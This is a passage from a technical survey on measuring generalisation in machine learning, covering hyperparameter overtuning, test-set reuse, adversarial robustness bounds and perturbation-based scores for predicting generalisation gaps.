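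One of those two collections came from a controlled experiment, so Schneider and colleagues could estimate what makes overtuning more likely. The experiment ran 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each, on datasets of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples. Their estimates imply that moving from 500 examples to 5,000 roughly halves the odds of overtuning, and that replacing a single validation set with five rounds of five-fold cross-validation cuts them by nearly 40%. The odds are five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, as for a simple linear model. Adaptive searches, which learn from earlier results, overtuned slightly more often than random search but lost less performance when they did.

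Repeated cross-validation is the simplest defence, though it takes more computing. Schneider and colleagues cite a study in which setting aside extra data just for the final choice made the results worse, because the search then had less data to work with.

Textbooks treat tuning on the test set as the worst offence of this kind, but it is common. The official PyTorch training example for ImageNet keeps whichever version of the network scores best on the same images that researchers use for reporting results, and the developers of the language model BERT chose settings using the same data they reported results on. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to measure the effect of this practice. Their benchmarks were MNIST-1D (a simplified version of the handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and three small language tasks (RTE, MRPC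 and CoLA). For each of the five benchmarks, they ran 30 searches on each of eight network designs, with 30 random configurations per search.

For every search they drew a new split into training, validation and test data, with validation and test sets of equal size. From the same 30 trained models, they picked one configuration by validation score and another by test score, and compared the two on the test set. The difference is the inflation due to tuning on the test set. The table shows this next to the inflation that the best-of-many calculation predicts for 30 independent, equally good models with the benchmark's average accuracy.

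| Benchmark | Test items per search | Measured inflation, by design (points) | Predicted for 30 independent, equal models (points) | Change in the ranking of the eight designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | about 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 3.7 | none |
| CIFAR-10 | about 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.5 | none |
| RTE | about 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 4.2 | none |
| MRPC | about 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 2.7 | one neighbouring pair swapped |
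| CoLA | about 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 1.8 | one neighbouring pair swapped |

Tuning on the test set always inflated the average score, but by much less than the calculation for independent, equally good models predicts. Real configurations differ in quality, and the better ones tend to score higher on both sets. On CIFAR-10, selecting by validation score and selecting by test score gave equally good configurations in 48% of the searches, and nearly always the same one. In 35 of the 40 combinations of design and benchmark, the inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between repeated searches.

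The inflation on CIFAR-10 didn't carry over to the 2,000 new images that Recht and colleagues had collected. When Fregonara and colleagues scored the chosen configurations on those images, the ones tuned on the validation set averaged 86.16% and the ones tuned on the test set averaged 86.12%.

Tuning on the test set raised all the designs' scores by similar amounts, so their rankings stayed almost the same. A stable ranking therefore doesn't prove that scores are free of inflation, which weakens one argument from the replication studies. The size of the inflation is better evidence. On CIFAR-10 it was under 0.2 points, while the drops on new images were at least 3 points.

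Comparing a design tuned on the test set with rivals tuned on the validation set is much less safe. When Fregonara and colleagues did this, 18 of the 40 designs overtook a rival that they had trailed. Trying 30 random configurations is also only a mild form of reuse, because the searches didn't learn from earlier scores as a research community does when it builds on published results for a decade.

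### Rebuilding the test set from altered copies

All these checks needed fresh images, a private test set or thousands of training runs, so someone with only a finished model and an old test set can't use them. In 2019, Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári proposed a way to look for overfitting with the old test set alone, in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*. Of the perturbation tests in this literature, theirs comes closest to replacing fresh test data, and it relies on a known mathematical relation between the altered items and the originals.

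The perturbation is a small shift of the image. For each test image that the model classifies correctly, the procedure tries every shift of up to five pixels in each direction. If any shift causes a mistake, the procedure replaces the image with the shifted copy that produces the most confident mistake. All other images stay unchanged, and the original labels still apply.

The model naturally makes more mistakes on the altered test set than on the original. To recover the ordinary error rate, the procedure gives each mistake a weight. Let P(x) be the probability of drawing image x from the original distribution, and P′(x) its probability after the alteration. The model's true error rate R is the total probability of the images it gets wrong, and multiplying and dividing by P′(x) doesn't change it:

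$$R=\sum_{x\ \text{misclassified}}P(x)=\sum_{x\ \text{misclassified}}P'(x)\,h(x),\qquad h(x)=\frac{P(x)}{P'(x)}$$

The second sum is an average over the altered distribution, in which each mistake counts h(x) and each correct answer counts zero. A test set of m altered images is a sample from that distribution, so averaging the same values over the test set estimates R. Like the ordinary error rate, this estimate is unbiased if the model is independent of the test set.

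The weight h(x) is a density ratio, and for most perturbations nobody can calculate it. For small shifts it reduces to counting. An image x that the model gets wrong stays where it is, and some number n(x) of correctly classified neighbours move onto it. If an image and its shifted copies are equally likely to occur, then P′(x) = (1 + n(x)) P(x), and

$$h(x)=\frac{1}{1+n(x)}$$

Suppose images come in groups of three equally common versions that differ only by a small shift, and the model gets one version wrong in three groups out of ten. Its true error rate is 10%. A typical test set of ten images contains one that the model gets wrong, two that it gets right but that have a misclassified neighbour, and seven from groups it gets entirely right. The procedure moves the two onto their misclassified neighbours, which gives three mistakes, or 30%. Each mistake has a weight of 1/3, because two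 neighbours move onto each misclassified image and make it three times as common. The weighted error rate is 3 × 1/3 ÷ 10 = 10%, the same as on the original images.

Now suppose years of tuning have made the model correct on exactly these ten images but not on their neighbours. The ordinary test error is zero. Three of the ten images have a neighbour that the model gets wrong, so the weighted error rate is still 10%. The difference between the two estimates reveals the overfitting, because the shifted copies include images that nobody tuned on.

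If the model is independent of the test set, the weighted estimate also varies no more than the ordinary one. In the example, its variance is about a quarter as large, so using the altered copies reduces variance as much as having nearly four times as many labelled images would. The reduction depends on how many images the shifts can cause the model to misclassify.

To decide whether a difference is too large for chance, Werpachowski and colleagues calculate for each image its weighted error after alteration minus its ordinary error before. In the example, this is −2/3 for the image that was wrong from the start, +1/3 for each of the two that moved, and zero for the rest, which adds up to zero. Under independence the expected value of the average is zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, its distance from zero is at most

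$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\ln(3/\delta)}{m}}+\frac{4.5\,\ln(3/\delta)}{m}$$

where σ² is the variance of the differences. If the observed average lies further out, the test rejects independence. The smallest δ at which it does so is the p-value, and a p-value near zero is strong evidence that the model depends on the data. Working with differences for the same image cancels much of the random variation that the two estimates share.

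They first applied the test to VGG16, a standard ImageNet network, and its own training set, where the model was known to depend on the data. On all 1,271,167 training images, the test rejected independence with 99.9994% confidence. It detected the dependence only when the procedure chose the most damaging shift, not when it used random shifts or the smallest shift that caused a mistake. On the 50,000 test images the p-value was 0.96, so there was no sign of overfitting. For ResNet-50, another standard network, they averaged over 120 separately trained copies and got a p-value of 1.

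The result for the test set means little because the overfitting test has little power at that size. When Werpachowski and colleagues ran it on random samples of the training set about as large as the test set, it didn't detect overfitting in them either, although the network had trained on those images. The margin in the formula shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of images, so the difference has to be about five times as large with 50,000 images as with 1.27 million. A developer with a test set of ordinary size therefore can't take a high p-value as reassurance.

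The test can also barely detect plain selection bias. Picking the best of 100 equally good models lowers its test error by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, and the difference between the two estimates can shift by at most the same number of its own standard deviations. But for a p-value of 0.05, the first term of the formula alone requires a shift of √(2 ln 60), or 2.9, standard deviations. So on average the test would miss the best of 100, and a larger test set wouldn't help, because the bias and the shift needed to detect it shrink together. An experiment in the paper's first preprint agrees with this. Across 1,250 training runs of one network on CIFAR-10, the runs with the lowest test errors tended to have lower p-values, but Werpachowski and colleagues concluded that the test had only a limited ability to detect the choice of the luckiest run.

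That preprint, from March 2019, also reported strong evidence of overfitting to the CIFAR-10 test set. The p-value averaged 0.028 over the 1,250 runs, and was between 0.014 and 0.033 for a second family of networks. The published paper leaves these results out and notes that the method doesn't suit CIFAR-10 or MNIST because their images are centred. If photographers or editors have put the object in the middle, a shifted copy is less likely to occur than the original, so the counting formula for h(x) is wrong. A difference between the two estimates might then come from wrong weights instead of overfitting. The preprint's experiments also enlarged and cropped the small CIFAR-10 images so that they could be shifted without losing pixels, which meant the networks were tested on a modified dataset.

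The equal-likelihood condition is the hardest to satisfy, and it rules out most stronger perturbations. The method assumes that every image has one correct label and that shifting never changes it. The calculation also needs spare pixels around the image, because finding which neighbours move onto a copy means checking shifts of shifts. With shifts of five pixels, that takes a border of 15 pixels, and the ImageNet images had 16.

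Even when the test detects overfitting, it doesn't show the model's true accuracy. In an artificial problem in the preprint, Werpachowski and colleagues trained a linear model on half of its 1,000 test items, after making it almost unable to use the one informative feature. Its true error was about 50%, the same as random guessing. With perturbations of suitable strength, the test rejected independence between the model and the test set almost every time. The weighted estimate was higher than the ordinary test error, as expected, but still below the true error. They could measure the shortfall only because they could generate unlimited fresh labelled examples.

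## Does robustness to perturbations imply good generalisation, or the reverse?

Without a formula like the one Werpachowski and colleagues used, testers usually just report accuracy on the altered inputs. Readers can be completely wrong when they infer from high accuracy on these inputs that a model will do well on new data, or when they expect a model that does well on new data to cope with tiny changes. One theorem does derive a small gap from robustness, but its conditions are much stronger than what the usual tests check.

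### Accurate models that fail on slightly altered inputs

An adversarial perturbation is a change designed to fool a particular model and kept within a size limit, whereas common corruptions such as blur and noise don't target any model. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, meaning that each colour value of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8, which people rarely notice. A model's robust accuracy is the share of examples it gets right under every change within the limit. Nobody can try every change, so testers use a step-by-step search. If the search misses a damaging change, the measured robust accuracy is too high.

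A model can have high held-out accuracy and very low robust accuracy. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) points out that this is possible as long as the misclassified inputs are rare under the data distribution. Nearly every photograph may have a misclassified neighbour a few brightness steps away, but cameras almost never produce that exact neighbour, so it almost never appears in a validation set.

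The proof is for a simple two-class problem. Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input is a list of d numbers, equal to y times a fixed list θ plus independent normal noise. The entries of θ are around 1 in size, and the noise has standard deviation σ = c·d^(1/4), where c is a small constant. When d is large, the noise in each number is much larger than the contribution from θ, so a classifier has to add up weak evidence from all of them.

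One training example is enough to learn this task. The classifier's weights are that example's input multiplied by its label, and it classifies a new input by the sign of a score, the weighted sum of the input's numbers. The parts that come from θ contribute θ₁² + … + θ_d² = d to the score, towards the correct label. The noise contributes on the order of σ²√d = c²d, which is much less than d if c is small. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this classifier is wrong on at most 1% of new examples. It also gets its one training example right, so its gap is at most one percentage point.

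Suppose an adversary can move each number by up to r. The most damaging attack moves each number against the sign of its weight, lowering the score by r times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Each weight is mostly noise of size σ, so the score falls by roughly r·d·σ, or c·r·d^(5/4). For large d, even a small r cancels the d points of evidence. Averaging n training examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, so the classifier stays accurate under the attack once n is larger than about r²σ², which is proportional to r²√d.

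The theorems agree with this rough calculation. For r between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, a robust error of at most 1% is achievable with

$$n \ge C_1\, r^2\sqrt{d}$$

examples, where C₁ is a constant. Conversely, if θ is drawn at random and

$$n \le C_2\,\frac{r^2\sqrt{d}}{\ln d}$$

then every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is practically a coin flip. With r fixed, an input 100 times as long needs about ten times as many examples for robust learning, while ordinary learning still needs one. The constants are unspecified, so the theorem gives no actual number of examples for real images.

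The lower bound applies to any method and any kind of model. The proof uses one fixed shift per class, so the adversary doesn't need to know the classifier. But the number of extra examples needed depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also study inputs whose numbers are all −1 or +1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, in proportion to d up to logarithmic factors. Rounding every number to −1 or +1 before classifying removes the perturbation, so one example is enough again. The pixels of MNIST's handwritten digits are nearly all black or white, which may be why robustness is much easier to achieve there.

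### Robust accuracy has a gap of its own

The standard way to make a network robust is adversarial training, which attacks each batch of training images and then updates the weights to classify the attacked images correctly. When Schmidt and colleagues did this on MNIST, accuracy on attacked images was around 90% for the test set and not much higher for the training set. On CIFAR-10, the network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of the attacked test images correctly, a gap of about 50 points. It still classified about 87% of the unaltered test images correctly.

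Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this gap also widens during adversarial training, contrary to what people expect from ordinary training. Developers usually run ordinary training for as long as they can, because test accuracy keeps improving or at least does not fall. In adversarial training, robust test accuracy peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines, while the robust loss on the training data keeps falling. Rice and colleagues call this "robust overfitting". The table gives their results for perturbations that change each colour value by no more than a set amount.

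| Dataset | Limit | Best robust test accuracy during training | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

A developer who attacked only the training images would see the score rise while robustness on new images fell. A small held-out set can reveal the problem. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and stopped training a smaller network when its robust accuracy on them was highest. Its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best version of that network chosen using the test set.

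None of the usual measures against overfitting did better than early stopping alone. Larger networks were more robust, but their robust accuracy also declined late in training. Adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier and stopping early lowered the robust error to 40.2%. Early stopping also accounted for much of the field's apparent progress. TRADES, a newer method, had a reported robust error of 43.4%, and plain adversarial training reached 43.2% when Rice and colleagues stopped it early.

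### The price in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered data. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, prove that this drop in performance can grow as training data is added. The "gap" in their title is the difference in test loss between a robust model and an ordinary one on the same unaltered data, not a generalisation gap in the usual sense.

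They also use normally distributed classes, with a linear classifier whose weights may not exceed a fixed size. Each weight depends on how far its input number points towards the correct label, averaged over the training data. Ordinary training sets the weight to the largest permitted size, with the sign of that average. Adversarial training does the same if the average is larger than r in magnitude, and otherwise sets the weight to zero, because an adversary could cancel the evidence from that input number.

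Suppose the true average is μ for every input number. If r is greater than μ, adversarial training keeps a number only when noise has pushed its average above r, which happens less often as the data accumulate. Ordinary training gets better, so the difference between the two models increases with every added example. If r is smaller than μ, the difference grows at first but eventually disappears, because both models end up using every number. With noise ten times as large as μ and r at 90% of μ, the difference grows until there are at least 460 examples.

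Much larger training sets have nevertheless helped in practice. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained on 300 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images and reached 74% robust accuracy, about three points above the previous record. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the 186 models in RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. The best CIFAR-10 model in that collection has 75.28% robust accuracy at the 8/255 limit and 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 99.5% on unaltered images for the best ordinary model. The newest models collected date from 2024.

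Part of the difference in ordinary accuracy comes from comparing different kinds of network, so Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary ones of exactly the same design, where figures existed. The robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Only two of 184 robust models beat their matched ordinary models, both by about 0.4 points.

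Robust overfitting, where robust training error is low but test error is high, remains a problem. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls it a "central failure mode" and says early stopping and weight averaging only partly fix it. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes it as a persistent challenge. Theory has become more precise about when it happens. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves, for a two-layer network, that adversarial training can fit the training data perfectly and keep robust test error small if the signal in the data is strong enough relative to the noise and the perturbation. This fails beyond a certain perturbation size.

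Researchers have also used adversarial training on models that learn from images and text together. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) applies it from the start of training, on image–caption pairs crawled from the web. Image–text models also show a gap. In *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026), a model adapted to some classes of image correctly classified 27.5% of attacked images from those classes and 15.7% from other classes, averaged over 11 datasets. In the same experiments, an existing training method showed a similar gap in robust loss at every learning rate and training length tried.

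More training data also makes models more robust to visible alterations such as masks and changes of style, but the gain is small. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found that ten times as much training data lowered the attack success rate by only about three percentage points.

Even perfect scaling would not bring measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated their results and predicted a plateau near 90%. They then showed people attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would also plateau near 90%, because roughly one attacked image in ten no longer looked like its original label. So a change of 8/255, though assumed to be harmless, sometimes makes the original label wrong.

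### Robust models that are wrong

A classifier that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly stable under perturbation, but in a balanced two-class problem it is right on only 50% of new examples. Its robust accuracy is also 50%, and by Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound, no learning algorithm with too little data can achieve higher robust accuracy than that.

Checking accuracy as well as stability will catch the constant classifier. The memoriser is harder to catch, because its answers on the training data are both correct and stable. Let D be the distance from a training point to the nearest training point with a different label. If a tester moves the point by less than D/2, then by the triangle inequality it is still closer to its original position than to any differently labelled point. The nearest stored point therefore has the correct label, so the memoriser still answers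 correctly.

In high dimensions, D can be much larger than the usual perturbations. Suppose the training set is 50,000 images of random pixels in CIFAR-10's format, 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, with labels assigned by coin flip. Two such images are typically about √(3,072/6) = 22.6 apart, and even the closest pair is almost certainly more than 20 apart. An attack within the 8/255 limit moves an image by at most (8/255)·√3,072, or 1.7. The memoriser therefore has 100% robust accuracy on its training data, and would keep it under attacks more than five times as strong, but it labels new images correctly only half the time.

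Attacking new images gives the opposite result. A new random image is almost equally far from many stored images, so a small perturbation can change which one is nearest. If the adversary moves every pixel value by 8/255 towards one of the closest images with the other label, the squared distance to that image falls by about 64, while the squared distance to a typical stored image falls by about 32. Squared distances to the closest stored images differ by only a few units, so the attack nearly always succeeds and the memoriser's robust accuracy on new images is close to zero.

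A tester could detect this instability without labels by perturbing new inputs and counting how often the memoriser's answers change. But the constant classifier would also pass that test, as would any model whose wrong answers stay the same under perturbation.

### Xu and Mannor's theorem

*Robustness and Generalization* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) derives generalisation from a form of robustness. It divides the set of all possible examples (inputs with their labels) into K regions, which are fixed before seeing any training data. A learning algorithm is (K, ε)-robust if the loss of the model it trains on any training example differs by at most ε from its loss on any other possible example in the same region. The value of ε may depend on the training data.

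If the n training examples are independent draws from the distribution and the loss is always between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|\text{loss on new data} - \text{training loss}| \le \varepsilon + M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

For error rates, M is 1 and the left-hand side is the size of the generalisation gap.

The proof splits the gap into two parts. A new example's loss is at most ε above that of a training example in the same region, which gives the first term. The square-root term accounts for the chance that the training set contains too many examples from some regions and too few from others. The K ln 2 is there because K regions can be combined into 2^K sets and the bound has to hold for all of them at once, much as the margin for k models had to hold for every model.

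This sampling term depends almost entirely on the ratio of K to n. The table gives its value for 50,000 training examples, M = 1 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05).

| Regions (K) | Sampling term |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.054 |
| 10,000 | 0.53 |
| 100,000 | 1.67 |

With 100,000 regions, the theorem's bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing, because a gap between two error rates can't exceed 1. With ε = 0, the theorem guarantees a gap of at most five percentage points only if K, the number of regions, is at most about 85.

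The theorem works well for crude models. Suppose a classifier divides the input space into 50 fixed regions and predicts the majority training label in each. With two possible labels, K = 100, and ε is zero because all examples with the same region and label get the same loss. The gap is therefore at most 5.4 points. This classifier can't fit coin-flip labels as the memoriser does. With 1,000 training examples in each region, it would be right on about 51.3% of them and on 50% of new ones. The constant classifier needs only two regions, one for each label, so its gap is at most 1.3 points. Its accuracy is still 50%, which the theorem allows because it bounds only the gap.

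The memoriser also satisfies the definition with ε = 0. Xu and Mannor show that a classifier whose answer stays the same within a distance γ of every training point meets the definition if each region is at most γ across. But then no region can hold two training points with different labels. If all regions were equally likely, it would take about 600 million of them to give 50,000 examples with coin-flip labels a reasonable chance of avoiding every such clash. The memoriser is perfectly robust in the regions that contain training points, but a new example would land in one of them less than once in 10,000 times.

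### Why K explodes, and what Kawaguchi improved

The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of values in each input. If an input has d values between 0 and 1, cubes with sides of 0.1 divide the space into 10^d regions, even before counting labels. Five values give 100,000 regions, so with 50,000 examples the theorem already guarantees nothing, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values.

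Larger regions reduce K, but examples in the same region are less alike, so ε rises. With a loss of 0 or 1, ε is also either 0 or 1, and it is 1 if any region contains both a training example the model gets right and a possible example it gets wrong. With a loss that varies smoothly, ε can lie in between.

Xu and Mannor left the dependence on K as an open problem. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, replaced most of it with T, the number of regions that contain at least one training example. For M = 1, their sampling term is

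$$(\sqrt2+1)\sqrt{\frac{T\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{2T\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}$$

K now appears only inside a logarithm, and this requires no further assumptions about the distribution, because T can be counted from the training data. With 50,000 examples, K = 100,000 and T = 100, the term falls from 1.67 to 0.48. The improvement is large when data cluster in a few places, as real data tend to.

The new formula still doesn't make the bound useful for raw images. With K = 10^3072, the logarithm alone is about 7,077, and even if every training image fell into one region, the term would be 1.19. Kawaguchi and colleagues also projected the inputs of several image datasets onto three random directions, which cut K to 100 and T to below 30. When K is that small, the older formula usually gives a tighter bound. For 60,000 examples it gives 0.05, while the new one gives 0.16 at T = 30. Three random projections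 also keep little information about what an image shows, so ε is likely to be 1.

Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, tested the improved bound on 20 networks trained on ImageNet, using 10,000 regions. The bound exceeded 1 for every network, mostly because ε was 1. Xu and Mannor have a version of their theorem that allows exceptions and adds a penalty equal to the share of training examples excepted, but it would hardly have helped. When Than and colleagues let each region have its own ε and averaged over the training examples, the bound barely changed, so almost every example was in a region with ε = 1.

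They then derived bounds that use average losses within regions instead of the worst case. The tightest of these was below 1 for every network and tracked test accuracy closely. For the most accurate network, which is wrong on 15.9% of test images, the bound on the error was 44%. But calculating this bound requires the average loss of new examples in each region, which Than and colleagues estimated with ImageNet's 50,000 labelled validation images. Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't use regions, gives the network's error rate to within 0.7 percentage points with the same images and the same 99% confidence.

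### Which perturbations and which points

Robustness around training points implies good generalisation only if the perturbations reach as far as the places where new examples fall. Attacks of 8/255 explore a cube around each training image with sides of 16/255, and it would take roughly 10^3,700 such cubes to fill the space of possible CIFAR-10 images. Real photographs occupy only a tiny part of that space, so the relevant distance is from a typical new image to the nearest training image with the same label. A developer can measure that only with labelled new images, though distances from unlabelled images to their nearest training image give a lower limit. If the distance is greater than the size of the perturbations, this theorem gives no guarantee about new images, even for a network that passes the test. The test may still help with the weaker task of ranking networks against one another.

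The theorem also requires the loss to stay nearly constant for every possible example in the region. An attack that searches for the worst change comes closer to checking this than a sample of random changes, but neither can prove it. The training accuracy also has to be high.

Conversely, good generalisation implies only a much weaker kind of robustness. Xu and Mannor prove that an algorithm's gap vanishes as the data grow if and only if the algorithm is "weakly robust", meaning that the trained model's average loss is barely higher when measured on almost any other dataset of the same size drawn from the same distribution as the training set. The perturbation in this definition is a complete set of fresh labelled data.

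## Can perturbing a trained network predict its generalisation gap without held-out data?

Xu and Mannor's bound guarantees almost nothing about a real image network, but a developer choosing among trained networks doesn't need a guarantee. If labelled data is too scarce to set any aside, a perturbation test that only ranked the networks by generalisation gap would let the developer do without a validation set. Researchers have proposed dozens of scores for ranking networks this way, most of which can be computed from a network's weights and training data alone. In 2020 a public contest compared such scores under common rules.

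### The 2020 contest

Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) organised the contest for one of the main machine-learning conferences and describe it in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*. Entrants submitted a program that received a trained image classifier and its training data, and had to return one number that was larger for networks with larger generalisation gaps. The program had about five minutes per network on a graphics processor, with no access to held-out images or the internet.

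The organisers grouped the networks into eight tasks. Networks in the same task shared a general design and training data but differed in settings such as depth, width, dropout and batch size (the number of examples used for each weight update). One CIFAR-10 task contained all 96 combinations of six settings. Entrants could test their programs on two tasks with known gaps. The organisers used two more tasks for a public leaderboard and the last four, which entrants had not seen, to choose the winner.

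The organisers trained the networks to nearly 100% training accuracy, so ranking them by gap amounted to ranking them by held-out accuracy. Two networks with the same design and regularisation could still differ by up to 20 percentage points in test accuracy. The organisers measured the true gaps using many held-out labels, which the entrants' programs never saw.

### How the contest scored a ranking

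The organisers scored programs using conditional mutual information because they wanted to reward information that the networks' settings don't already contain. A simpler score, the share of pairs of networks that a program puts in the right order, would not do this. If deeper networks happened to have smaller gaps, a program that only counted layers would order many pairs correctly, although the developer already knows the number of layers.

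Two yes-or-no questions apply to each pair of networks: whether the first network has the larger gap, and whether the program gave it the larger number. Mutual information measures how much the answer to the second question reduces uncertainty about the first. Dividing it by the initial uncertainty gives a scale from 0, where the program's numbers give no information about which gap is larger, to 1, where they determine which is larger.

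To make the measure conditional, the organisers sort the networks into groups that share some settings, such as depth and learning rate. They compare networks only within a group and average the results over the groups. They repeat this for different choices of settings and keep the lowest result. The layer-counting program scores 0 because it gives the same number to every network in a group of equal depth.

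Entrants' papers print the result multiplied by 100. If a program orders the same share p of pairs correctly in every group, and both answers to each question are equally common, its score is

$$100\,\bigl[1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\bigr]$$

Guessing orders 50% of pairs correctly and scores 0. A score of 21 corresponds to ordering about 76% of pairs correctly, and a score of 42 to about 86%. The formula is symmetric, so a program that orders only 24% of pairs correctly also scores about 21, because reversing its answers would make 76% of them correct. But a developer needs some networks with known gaps to learn that the answers should be reversed.

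### Halfway between two training images

Natekar and Sharma (2020) describe their winning entry in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*. Their program averages two training images with the same label pixel by pixel and checks whether the network gives the blend that label. The error rate on many such blends is the first half of the score. Computing it requires no new labels, because each blend takes the label its two source images share.

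The other half is the Davies–Bouldin index, which measures how well a layer inside the network separates the classes. For two classes, it adds the average distance of each class's examples from their own centre, then divides by the distance between the two centres. If both averages are 1, the ratio is 0.2 when the centres are 10 apart and 0.5 when they are 4 apart. The index averages these ratios over the classes, and a high value means that the classes overlap. The program predicts the gap by multiplying the index by the error rate on blends.

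Natekar and Sharma blended images instead of rotating them or adding noise because an alteration can move the data "into a neighbourhood that the model has never seen". All networks are likely to give more or less random answers there, including those that generalise well, so they warn that accuracy on the altered images may be no guide to test accuracy. This happens easily when inputs have thousands of values, because an altered image can be close to a training image and still be unlike anything in the training set. A rotation test also favours networks that were trained on rotated images, whatever their generalisation gaps. Blending moves an image only towards another training image.

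The results on the two public tasks support this only partly. The networks' performance on images altered by contrast and colour changes, zooming and flips scored 1.54 on CIFAR-10 and 6.61 on SVHN. The error rate on blends scored 22.75 on SVHN but 0.00 on CIFAR-10. Natekar and Sharma also found that the Davies–Bouldin index's score depends heavily on the choice of layer. On CIFAR-10 it scored 1.76 at the first layer and 25.22 at the third layer from the end. To find out which layer works, a developer has to compare the index with gaps measured on held-out data.

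They expected blending to expose networks that have memorised wrong labels, because a blend of two unrelated images that share a label by accident should confuse the network. The memoriser shows that this needn't happen. The random-pixel images it stored in the previous section are typically 22.6 apart, so a blend of two is 11.3 from each parent. The blend is typically √(3,072/8), or 19.6, from any other stored image. The nearest stored image is therefore one of the parents, and both have the label expected for the blend. The memoriser gets every blend right, so the test predicts no gap, but the memoriser's real gap is 50 points. Neural networks don't store their training images in this way, so the test may still work on them.

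### A curve instead of a single strength

Natekar and Sharma test only one strength of perturbation, the halfway blend. Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, test a range of strengths. They blend each training image x with another image x′ to get (1 − a)x + ax′, measure the network's accuracy for values of a from 0 to 0.5, and plot accuracy against a to get what they call a perturbation response curve.

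The Gi-score reduces the curve to one number. It is based on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. For each blending strength a, the accumulated area is the area under the accuracy curve from 0 to a. An ideal network has accuracy 1 at every strength, so its accumulated area equals a, and a real network's is smaller. Plotting accumulated area against a gives one curve for each network. The Gi-score is the area between these two curves, divided by the area under the ideal one. It is 0 for a network that makes no mistakes at any strength, and it rises as the network becomes more sensitive to blending.

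Suppose a network's accuracy falls as 1 − a, from 100% on the original images to 50% on halfway blends. Its accumulated area is a − a²/2, which is a²/2 less than the ideal. The area between the two accumulated curves is

$$\int_0^{0.5}\frac{a^2}{2}\,da=\frac{1}{48}$$

The area under the ideal curve is the integral of a over the same range, which is 1/8. The Gi-score is (1/48) ÷ (1/8) = 1/6, or about 0.17.

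Now suppose another network stays at 100% until a = 0.4 and then drops in a straight line to 50% at a = 0.5. A test with halfway blends alone can't distinguish the two networks, since both get half of those blends right. But the second network's Gi-score is 1/150, or about 0.007. Early mistakes count for more in the Gi-score because a loss of accuracy at a small strength also lowers the accumulated area at every larger strength. Schiff and colleagues found real pairs of networks with nearly equal accuracy on halfway blends but very different generalisation gaps. In the examples they show, the network with the larger gap lost accuracy sooner.

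They applied the scores to all 550 networks in the contest's eight tasks. The table compares the winning entry, the accuracy on halfway blends alone, and the Gi-score for blends within a class. VGG and NiN are standard image network designs, and batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network to a standard spread.

| Task | Winning entry | Halfway blends alone | Gi-score |
|---|---|---|---|
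| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 25.86 | 14.18 | 30.54 |
| SVHN, NiN | 32.05 | 22.75 | 41.75 |
| CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 31.79 | 30.30 | 22.97 |
| CINIC-10, without | 15.92 | 19.51 | 11.46 |
| Oxford Flowers, NiN | 43.99 | 35.30 | 42.44 |
| Oxford Pets, NiN | 12.59 | 9.99 | 16.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG | 9.24 | 7.75 | 5.10 |
| Average | 21.43 | 17.48 | 21.41 |

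Using the whole curve clearly helps on average, but the Gi-score only matches the winner. The spread between tasks matters more than either average. By the formula above, the Gi-score orders about 86% of pairs correctly for networks trained on Oxford Flowers, but about 55% for VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, which is barely better than guessing. The dataset alone doesn't explain the failure, because the score did well on NiN networks trained on CIFAR-10.

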